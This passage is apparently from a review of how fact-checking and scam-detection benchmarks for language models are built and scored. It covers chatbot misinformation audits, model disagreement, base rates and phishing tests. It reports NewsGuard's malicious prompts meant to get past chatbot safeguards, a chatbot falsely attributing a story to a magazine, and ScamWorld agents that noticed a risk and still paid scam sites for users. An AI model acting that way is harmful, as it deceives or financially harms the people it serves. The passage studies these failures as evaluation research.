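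Some apparent errors in these tests may be errors in the labels. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify 40 errors from the four benchmarks, and both attributed 38% to wrong or debatable gold labels. The models agreed on 72% of the cases (kappa 0.55), but nobody checked their judgements against a person's. They also reviewed only errors, so the 38% is not the share of all benchmark labels that are wrong or debatable. Usmanova and colleagues suggest ignoring differences between systems of less than about five points, which is a sensible rule of thumb, but 40 cases are too few to establish that threshold.

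### Evidence that points the wrong way

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the RAGuard benchmark to test models on misleading evidence, which supports the wrong verdict rather than just leaving a claim open, as unhelpful evidence does. They took 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates from PolitiFact, about half of them true and half false, and used Google to find 16,331 Reddit posts on the same topics.

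GPT-4 then judged each claim using one post at a time. Zeng and colleagues labelled the post "supporting" if GPT-4 reached the correct verdict and "misleading" if it reached the wrong one. GPT-4 considered nearly three quarters of the posts unrelated, and 11% of all posts were misleading. These are the accuracies of five of the eight models they tested, all from 2023 to early 2025:

| Model | No posts | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
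|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 64% | 63% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 59% | 27% |

The results in the last column are the most dramatic but the hardest to interpret. Its posts were included because they misled GPT-4, so they are likely to mislead similar models. Only 788 of the claims have a misleading post, and those claims may be harder than the rest.

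The middle column is a fairer test because it covers the same claims as the first. All eight models did worse with the five posts than without them, by between half a point and 12 points, although the prompt warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. The result shows that forum posts alone can lower a model's score, but the models could search only Reddit. A normal web search would also find official records and news reports.

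Zeng and colleagues also tested four people on 64 of the claims. The two who knew little about politics did better with the posts, and the two with relevant PhD-level expertise did about equally well with or without them. This suggests that people can cope with such posts, but four people are too few to show how well.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested how deliberately damaging evidence affects accuracy. The original evidence came from fact-checking articles, after a model had removed the sentences that give away the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate on English claims with this evidence. Its accuracy fell to 56% when Shah deleted some of the most relevant sentences, and to 22% when Shah changed details in them instead. Changing more sentences lowered it to 17%.

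Nearly all the English claims are false, and Shah counts only "refuted" as correct. If an edited article appears to confirm a claim, "supported" is an accurate reading of that article, and the model has no other source that might expose the edit. The test therefore measures how much a model relies on the supplied text more than how well it reasons.

Language also made a large difference. With undamaged evidence, the same model was 18% accurate on Romanian claims and 51% accurate when Shah had those claims translated into English. Shah tested only two small models from 2024, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

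### Checking one claim inside a chatbot's answer

People who check a chatbot's answer usually see the whole answer, with true and false claims mixed together. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built JSFactCheckBench from such answers. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from older language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and one answer wrongly claimed that there is normally a fee.

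Three annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. The list leaves out two fact-checking sites to reduce the chance that a page gives away the verdict. Each claim has a date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Each claim also has an importance label. About a quarter are "main" claims, which directly answer the question, and most of the others are supplementary details.

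Niwa and colleagues tested four small open models adapted for Japanese, GPT-5.1 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026). These are macro-F1 scores on the 1,738 claims that can be checked:

| Model | Deciding passage | One page | Up to ten pages | Deciding passage and full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
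| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

When the models received the passage that had decided the label, their scores were within 0.08 of each other. When they had to find that passage among extracts from up to ten pages, the gap between the best and worst scores tripled to 0.25. Going from a single page to ten lowered the open models' scores by between 0.05 and 0.11 and barely changed those of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The ten extracts together are about as long as the single page and still include the passage, so the added difficulty is mainly in choosing the source.

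The gap does not always triple. When the prompt also states the date, it grows only from 0.11 to 0.19. Without Llama-3.1-Swallow, the weakest model, it barely grows (0.11 to 0.12). The scores in the first column may also be inflated. The annotators' guidelines call for no evidence link when the label is NEI, so if the models received an empty passage for those claims, it would have revealed the label.

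The last column shows a larger problem. All four open models' scores fell by about half when the prompt also contained the date, the original question and the full answer from which the claim came. LLM-jp-4 called 54% of claims "supported" when given the passage, and 93% when also given the answer, even though the prompt included instructions to judge only the target claim and a warning that the answer might be wrong.

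Niwa and colleagues think the open models treat the answer as evidence. This would explain the direction of the drift, since each claim was taken from its answer and the answer will nearly always agree with it. The open models are also small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so a larger open model might not have the problem.

A model can also have the highest overall accuracy but do worse than others on the claims that matter most. With one page of evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy (74.6%), just ahead of GPT-5.1, LLM-jp-4 and Qwen3-Swallow (74.1% each). But it was 67% accurate on main claims, while the other three scored between 70% and 71%. It ranked first overall because it was more accurate on supplementary claims, which are about two and a half times as common.

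All six models did worse on main claims than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. The mix of labels is nearly the same in both groups, so it does not explain the difference. Main claims may be harder because they concern the rumour itself. A model that accepts the false claim about the ambulance fee but correctly judges three details about how to call an ambulance scores 75%, even though it is wrong about the only thing the person asked.

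### What a score has to report

Usmanova and colleagues recommend that researchers include simple baselines, test several subjects, score retrieval separately from verdicts, give F1 for each label and estimate label quality. Niwa and colleagues would add the date, the permitted sources and the importance of each claim. Taken together with the other experiments, this means that a score is interpretable only if its report gives:

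- the model's version and the number of claims
- who found the evidence, where they looked, and whether the deciding passage was certain to be included
- the same model's scores with no evidence and with gold evidence
- the scores of a claim-only baseline and of a program that always gives the most common label
- everything else in the prompt, including its language, any surrounding text and whether the model may use its own knowledge
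- the date to which the gold labels apply, which can change the correct verdict, as in LiveFact
- whether each label belongs to a claim or to a claim and a passage together, and whether a claim can appear in both training and test data
- results for each label and for the claims that matter most, with an estimate of label errors

"Claude Opus 4.8 is 87% accurate at fact-checking" leaves out which claims the model was tested on and what evidence it had. It is more useful to say that the model gave the expected verdict on 55 of 63 AVeriTeC claims from 2021 or earlier when it had the annotators' own evidence, on 51 with no evidence, and on 24 after a single search. The margin of error on the 87% is about eight points either way.

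## What do tests of deployed chatbots and of users' own claims show?

Chatbots with web search reject most of the false news stories that testers ask them about, but the failure rates published for 2025 range from 5% to 40%. Much of that range comes from differences in how testers worded their questions and what they counted as a failure.

A test of a live chatbot is hard to repeat, unlike a benchmark such as AVeriTeC, which stays the same for years. The company may change the model without notice, and new pages about a current claim keep appearing on the web. Often nobody has yet established whether the claim is true. The chatbot also answers in prose, so someone has to decide whether "I found no official confirmation" counts as a correct verdict.

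### Asking before and after the fact-check appears

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim it checked, just before publishing its own article and again afterwards. In five months its staff found 39 major errors, most about images and videos. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

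Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, and all three corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Two Gemini models, however, kept calling an AI-generated picture of Earth real. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor. The corrections are examples of verdict leakage, so a tester who had started a week later would have recorded fewer errors by the same models.

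Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online, so its result is weak evidence of what the website would have answered earlier. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That objection is fairer, because a model that cannot open an image can only guess what it shows.

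Full Fact has also started a benchmark that measures consistency. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the main falsehoods around the sensitive political questions, but some gave outdated figures or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

### Five models on 997 claims from users

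In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), Lenz, a company that sells fact-checking, compared models' answers with one another instead of with gold labels. The company tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research on 1,000 claims that people had submitted to Lenz since May 2026. Lenz's software first rewrote the claims in neutral language. All the models could search the web, and each labelled every claim "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false". The prompt included a one-line definition of each label.

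The models gave usable verdicts on 997 claims, and on 63% of these at least one model differed from the others. The size of the difference varied a lot:

| Widest gap between any two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as "true" and "mostly true" | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps, "true" and "false" | 34 | 3% |

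Krippendorff's alpha, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.77. By Krippendorff's guidance, that is enough for tentative conclusions but below the 0.80 needed to rely on the labels.

The models also used the scale differently. Gemini answered "true" or "false" for 83% of the claims and Sonar for 43%, and the two agreed less often than any other pair (49%). If "true" is merged with "mostly true", the models' totals are much closer, with 60% to 73% of the claims on the true side and 23% to 28% on the false side. Two models with similar totals can still disagree about particular claims, but many of the disagreements seem to be about where one label ends and the next begins.

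Some of the 34 splits between "true" and "false" have a similar cause. For the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini chose "true", GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonar chose "false", and the other two chose "mostly true". The answer may depend on whether "illegal" requires a specific law against slavery. Another claim, that no lossless copy of a certain album exists, is nearly impossible to verify. The sensible verdict is "not enough information" (NEI), but the models could not choose it. A third claim was that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran. It seems a public record should settle this, yet two models called it true, one false and two mostly false.

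Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer to 145 claims, so its results include answers to 142 of them from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement between models may be random variation that would also appear if the same model judged the claims twice.

### Did the first version measure disagreement about words?

Lenz published an earlier version in May 2026, with different claims and mostly older models, and reported disagreement on 67% of claims. The labels were "true", "mostly true", "misleading" and "false". Lenz did not define them in the prompt and told the models not to explain their answers. Three of the five models had no web search.

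Jordanov presented that version to programmers on the forum Hacker News in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* (kostaj, 2026), and many of them objected to the labels. A statement can be both true and misleading, so two models could agree on every fact and still choose different labels. Simon Willison, a software developer, gave the example of a claim that incomplete forms are "among the most common reasons" for rejected Egyptian visa applications. The models split between "true" and "mostly true", which mean practically the same thing for such a vague claim.

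Jordanov replied that on 21% of the claims one model's answer was "true" and another's was "false", which is hard to explain by wording. But Willison had a second example, a claim about a Ukrainian drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. A model without search had no information about it, and its answer could only be a guess because "cannot verify" was not an option.

The August version defines its labels, drops "misleading", lets the models reason before answering and gives them all search. The share of claims with any disagreement fell only from 67% to 63%, but the share that split the models between "true" and "false" fell from 21% to 3%. The two versions are not strictly comparable, and a five-step scale makes it easier to avoid the extremes. Still, the fall in true/false splits suggests that many of the original ones came from the test's design, as its critics had argued.

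The new version still has no NEI option. Jordanov says some models had used such an option to avoid hard questions, and Jordanov and colleagues add that a refusal doesn't help the person asking. That argument is reasonable for a question with a known answer, but not for the one about the album. Lenz also sells fact-checking, so it benefits if people think ordinary chatbots are unreliable. It has published its prompt, claims and verdicts, so others can check the analysis.

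### When disagreement proves an error

If each claim has exactly one correct label, two models that choose different labels can't both be right. Jordanov and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum amount of error. Even if the most common label for each claim is always correct, at least one model is wrong on 63% of the claims.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count. The same data can be used to count wrong verdicts instead. One model dissented on 246 claims and two dissented on 274. On another 112 no verdict had a majority, so at least three models were wrong:

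minimum wrong verdicts = 246 × 1 + 274 × 2 + 112 × 3 = 1,130 of 4,985, or 23%

The average accuracy of the five models can therefore be at most 77%, if the labels exclude one another.

But neighbouring labels on this scale, such as "accurate" and "largely accurate with minor caveats", can both fairly describe the same claim, so a one-step difference does not prove that any model was wrong. If a verdict one step from the best answer is acceptable, "true" and "mixed" can both pass, because "mostly true" lies between them. Only a gap of three steps or more proves that at least one model was more than one step from the best answer, and 109 claims (11%) had such a gap. Even that conclusion assumes that the claim has one meaning and that the evidence can settle it.

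Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Suppose five models are each 80% accurate on true-or-false claims. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong together on about 1 claim in 3,000. But if they all rely on the same sources and make the same mistakes, they will agree on every claim and be wrong on one in five. Full Fact found that ChatGPT and all three Gemini models made the same mistake about a video of a September 2025 march in London, saying it showed a march from May 2026. Nobody has checked whether Lenz's five models were right on the 365 claims where they agreed.

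Lenz's models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. A low rating from even one of the five models was a useful warning of disagreement. The verdicts were two or more steps apart on 54% of claims when the lowest rating was 6 or below, compared with 3% when it was 9 or 10. Someone who asks a single chatbot sees only one rating, and the models use the scale differently. Gemini averaged 9.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 8.2. Without gold labels, it's impossible to tell from these ratings whether any of the models is well calibrated.

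### How NewsGuard counts failures

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, regularly tests about ten popular chatbots on ten false claims in the news. For each claim, it uses a neutral question, a leading question worded as if the claim were true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). For the false story that Ukraine had shelled one of its own historic monasteries, these might be "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and a request for a news report about the bombing.

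According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the test again in May, but its public summary does not include a percentage.

The best-known result, from August 2025, is in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In one year, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the spread of web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent news but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

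| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) counts both repeated false claims and missing answers as failures. The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year because chatbots left fewer questions unanswered. They debunked more false claims but also repeated more of them. The rise in repeated claims matters more if a refusal is better than a wrong answer, which it probably is for most people asking about the news.

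The failure rate in an earlier NewsGuard audit, from 2024, depends heavily on which answers count as failures. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the figures. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright, 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, 144 were refusals and 245 were debunkings. NewsGuard reported a rate of about 32%, which includes the answers with disclaimers. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 27%, while counting both them and the refusals raises it to 57%.

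The choice of stories also has a large effect. The failure rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes June's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each chatbot gives only 30 answers, one to each of three prompts for ten claims. The 10% that The Decoder reports for Claude in August 2025 amounts to three bad answers.

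Unlike the other two prompts, a malicious prompt tests whether a chatbot prevents misuse. A chatbot that writes a fake news report on request has failed that test, but it has not misled the person who asked. If chatbots fail more often on malicious prompts, an average over all three overstates the risk to someone with an honest question.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about each story, but used no malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was accurate from the start, analysed the claim or its source correctly and reached the right conclusion.

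Meta AI gave one of the failed answers when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google complained that many of the "failed" answers in the test had given useful context and links. A careful reader might have learned something from Meta AI's answer, but someone who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed a fake report.

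NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, using a narrower definition of failure. A chatbot's answer failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots did better than search engines by this measure, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The comparison is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot would usually search the web instead.

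### Why another test found only 5%

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by filling the web with false stories for them to absorb. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts about Russian disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They ran each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and two thirds of those came from Gemini.

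Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of its prompts or its scoring scheme, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own data help show how much each of these choices might matter.

Obscure topics explain only part of the gap, because most of this test was about obscure claims too. Five of the 13 prompts were adapted from NewsGuard's, and another five concerned details found only in Pravda stories. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate on those prompts would have been 13% (21 of 160).

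The treatment of disclaimers may not explain the rest, since counting answers with disclaimers added only about five points in NewsGuard's 2024 audit. Malicious prompts could account for much more. They make up a third of NewsGuard's usual set, so chatbots that obeyed all of them and answered everything else correctly would have a failure rate of 33%. A breakdown by type of prompt would show whether anything like this happened. NewsGuard also usually tests ten or eleven chatbots, and some of the others may be worse than the four in the smaller study.

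The 5% figure is also uncertain, because repeating a prompt 32 times across four chatbots produces many answers but doesn't test any new topics. Replacing one prompt that fooled none of the chatbots with one that fooled all of them every time would have raised the rate to about 13%.

Alyukov and colleagues' main evidence against grooming is that the chatbots cited Pravda sites in only 34 answers, all to the ten narrow prompts. The researchers attribute these citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can fill a void deliberately, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Most of the 34 answers were cautious about the claims, but about ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda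 site as a source of disinformation.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Researchers or journalists selected the questions in all of these tests. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) instead studied the requests that people made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, most of these requests concern politics, the economy and current events, though some are jokes.

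When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other false. That is far more than the 3% in Lenz's August test, even though a panel of five models has more chances to split this way than a pair. Newer models may explain some of the difference. Lenz had also tidied up its claims, while a post on X may be sarcastic or depend on a picture. Posts that people ask two bots about may also be unusually contentious.

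Renault and colleagues also had human fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so 64.0% is a fairer target for the bots than 100%. Snopes and PolitiFact, which choose the claims they check, agree with each other more often than that.

The developer versions of Grok did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Google and OpenAI had argued the opposite about their own models, saying that developer access made them look worse than the products people use. A score from one version may therefore be too high or too low for the other.

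People asked Grok and Perplexity more often about posts by Republicans than about posts by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. When the researchers revealed which bot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

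## What does a scam-detection score predict in real use?

A detector can be right 95% of the time in a test and still raise mostly false alarms in an ordinary inbox, because most real messages are legitimate. Suppose it catches 95% of scams (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate messages (its false-positive rate). In a test of 10,000 messages, half of them scams, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so its precision is 95%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are scams, it catches 95 of them but also flags 495 legitimate messages, so about 16% of its alarms are right. With b as the base rate, the share of messages that are scams:

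precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

| Share of messages that are scams | Alarms that are right | "Safe" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for hackers. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the other records, a third of its alarms are false. The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than recall. Likewise, at a base rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise the scam detector's precision only from 16% to 17%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise it to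 28%. Axelsson also expected that if false alarms were frequent, security staff would soon ignore all alarms.

The effect is easy to see in results for language models. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and Grok-3 (2025) on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. Accuracy was 95%, 94% and 88%. With the same prompt on 200 emails, of which 20 were phishing, precision was 58%, 68% and 34%. GPT-4o's figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the legitimate emails, which would have given it a precision of about 93% on a balanced set. (These numbers are approximate. The reported recall of 87.5% would mean 17.5 of the 20 phishing emails.)

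Some systems flag far more than 7% of legitimate mail. In *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a Gemini model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 4 Maverick and a detector called Jev all had a recall between 92% and 98%, but a precision of only 65% to 71%. Jev did best on both measures. Its scores imply that about half of the test emails were phishing and that it flagged nearly 40% of the legitimate ones. If only 1% of emails were phishing, about 1 in 40 of its alarms would be right. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes showing the model some of the user's past email as examples of what is normal for that person.

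Test makers can also build the base rate into the test. *PhreshPhish* provides sets of web pages at five base rates, from 5% down to 0.05%. At the lowest rate, if a detector catches 95% of phishing pages and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, fewer than 1 in 100 of the pages it flags would be phishing.

### When people have already picked out the message

A base rate of 1% might suit a filter that sees every message, but people usually paste a message into a chatbot because something about it seemed wrong. Among the Reddit posts that Topcuoglu and colleagues' annotators labelled either "scam" or "clean", 86% were scams. At that base rate, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right, but about a quarter of its "safe" verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,900 at a base rate of 1%.

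The calculation also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the mix of messages changes, which may not be true. The legitimate messages that worry people are often hard benign cases, like those in FraudSMSWalker, most of which the agents wrongly flagged. A false-positive rate measured on office newsletters is a poor guide to how often a detector would flag such messages.

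### Models that block email without asking

An email assistant that acts on its own checks messages without a user first picking out the suspicious ones. Litvak (2026) tested 11 fast, fairly cheap models in this role in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, using a benchmark called PhishNChips. It has 1,000 phishing emails built around real malicious links and 1,000 legitimate emails, all written by a language model. Each model reads every email and answers 1 to proceed with the link or 0 to block it.

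Litvak repeated the test with ten system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which users normally don't see. Six of these describe a general attitude. When told to put security first, the 11 models on average missed 7% of the phishing but blocked 57% of the legitimate email. When told to act as an efficient assistant to a busy boss, they missed 55% of the phishing and blocked 26% of the legitimate email. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 97% across the six prompts.

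Three other prompts told the models to look for particular signs of phishing. The table compares the average over the six general prompts with the best of these three for each model:

| Model | Recall, general prompts | False-positive rate, general prompts | Recall, best specific prompt | False-positive rate, best specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 97% | 70% | 90% | 5% |
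| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 95% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) | 72% | 25% | 97% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 62% | 11% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 33% | 15% | 94% | 4% |

A buyer comparing recall with general prompts would choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-4o-mini, but the two are nearly equal with specific prompts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the emails, which may have helped it recognise the legitimate ones.

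The specific prompts' scores are probably too high, because Litvak picked the best prompt for each model using the same emails that produced the scores. The legitimate emails are also unusual in that 98.4% of them link to the same domain as the sender's address, whereas real colleagues often send links to Google Docs or Zoom. When Litvak tried one of the specific prompts on 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. The same prompt also caught only 43% of the 73 phishing emails whose senders had prepared more carefully, compared with 85% of the rest.

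GPT-5.2, which had the best result, caught 93% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate ones. On this balanced set, that gives a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the emails it flagged were phishing. At a more realistic base rate, with 1% of emails being phishing, its precision would be 32%.

Litvak also varied the system prompt and the wording of the request separately for two Gemini models, and concluded that the system prompt matters much more. For Gemini 3 Flash, a security-minded system prompt raised recall by 32 points on average, and a security-minded request raised it by only 1. The request's average effect was small because it raised recall from 53% to 67% with a neutral system prompt but lowered it from 99% to 86% with a security-minded one. So the wording of a question may matter quite a lot to someone using a chatbot with no special instructions about security.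 Litvak does not give false-positive rates for this comparison, so some of the gains may come from blocking more of everything.

### Advising the target or being the target

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-R1*, tested whether models can resist a scammer who keeps trying. They started from 146 real frauds and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 2,141 new messages, half in English and half in Chinese. The messages cover fraudulent services, impersonation, phishing, fake jobs and online relationships. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three more versions of each message, adding credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal, for a total of 8,564 cases.

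The tested model receives the first version and replies. GPT-4o-mini classifies the reply as recognising the fraud, falling for it or requesting more details. If the reply requests details, the tested model receives the next version. The model fails if its replies still request details after four rounds.

In one setting the model is a helpful assistant advising someone, and in the other it plays a person who has received the message. These are the shares of frauds that five of the 15 models recognised:

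| Model (2024) | Fake jobs, as adviser | Fake jobs, playing the target | Impersonation, as adviser | Impersonation, playing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 74% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 1% | 96% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86% | 1% | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 1% | 97% | 66% |

Models score low on Fraud-R1 when they play the scam's target, and Yang and colleagues take this as a warning about using models to screen jobs or send applications. They may be right, but a model told to be a hopeful job-seeker could also be playing the part well, so an eager reply doesn't show that it would have advised a real job-seeker to accept. Every case in Fraud-R1 is fraudulent, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model mistakes a legitimate message for a scam.

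Later studies that reuse Fraud-R1 have mostly tested small or old models. *FraudShield* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini (2026) and a very small Qwen model, and added legitimate conversations to the test. When told to act as fraud analysts, the two models together refused 78% of the frauds and 21% of the legitimate conversations at the first message. By the end, they had refused 36% of the legitimate conversations, since every further message is another chance to refuse. Adding a computed summary of risk signals raised early refusals of fraud to at least 93%, but it also raised refusals of legitimate conversations to at least 84%.

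These percentages come from only 80 results each, and Jiang and colleagues pool the two models, so GPT-5.4-mini may score much better than the average. The percentages also depend on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies, the success rate on fraud fell by up to 30 percentage points in some runs, because a model could answer "reject" without identifying the fraud.

The best evidence on newer models is from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones so that they could run them safely on their own computers. Six models then carried out ordinary tasks on the sites, such as booking a rental or opening an investment account. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether each site was legitimate or a scam:

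| Model (2026) | Scams recognised when asked | Legitimate sites called scams | Went through with the scam during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 100% | 9% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 6% | 35% |

Scores for recognising scams barely predict which agents avoid them. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams when asked, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went through with fewer. The models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task when they were asked about those sites directly. The agents were doing an errand for a user, not playing the part of a victim, so role-play does not explain why they failed.

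In 45% of the cases where an agent completed a scam, it had already mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that the site said would not count towards the rent, then paid it to a private landlord. Agents that gave a reason for continuing usually cited the user's request, as if asking for a booking meant accepting any terms the site added. Agents completed 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

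Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the task warning that some websites may be scams. Across the three models they tried it on, this lowered the rate of completed scams by 24 points and task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. This suggests that much of the gap comes from whether the model is looking for fraud. Wu and colleagues also made sure that a sign of fraud appeared before the final step, which they had to add to about half of the scam sites, so real scam sites may show fewer signs.

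The zeros in the third column do not guarantee a low rate of false alarms in real use. A model that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate sites would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none in a sample of 53. If 1% of the sites it checked were scams, more than four fifths of its alarms would be false. Showing that a detector is good enough for everyday browsing would require testing it on thousands of legitimate sites.

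### Scams reworded to look less suspicious

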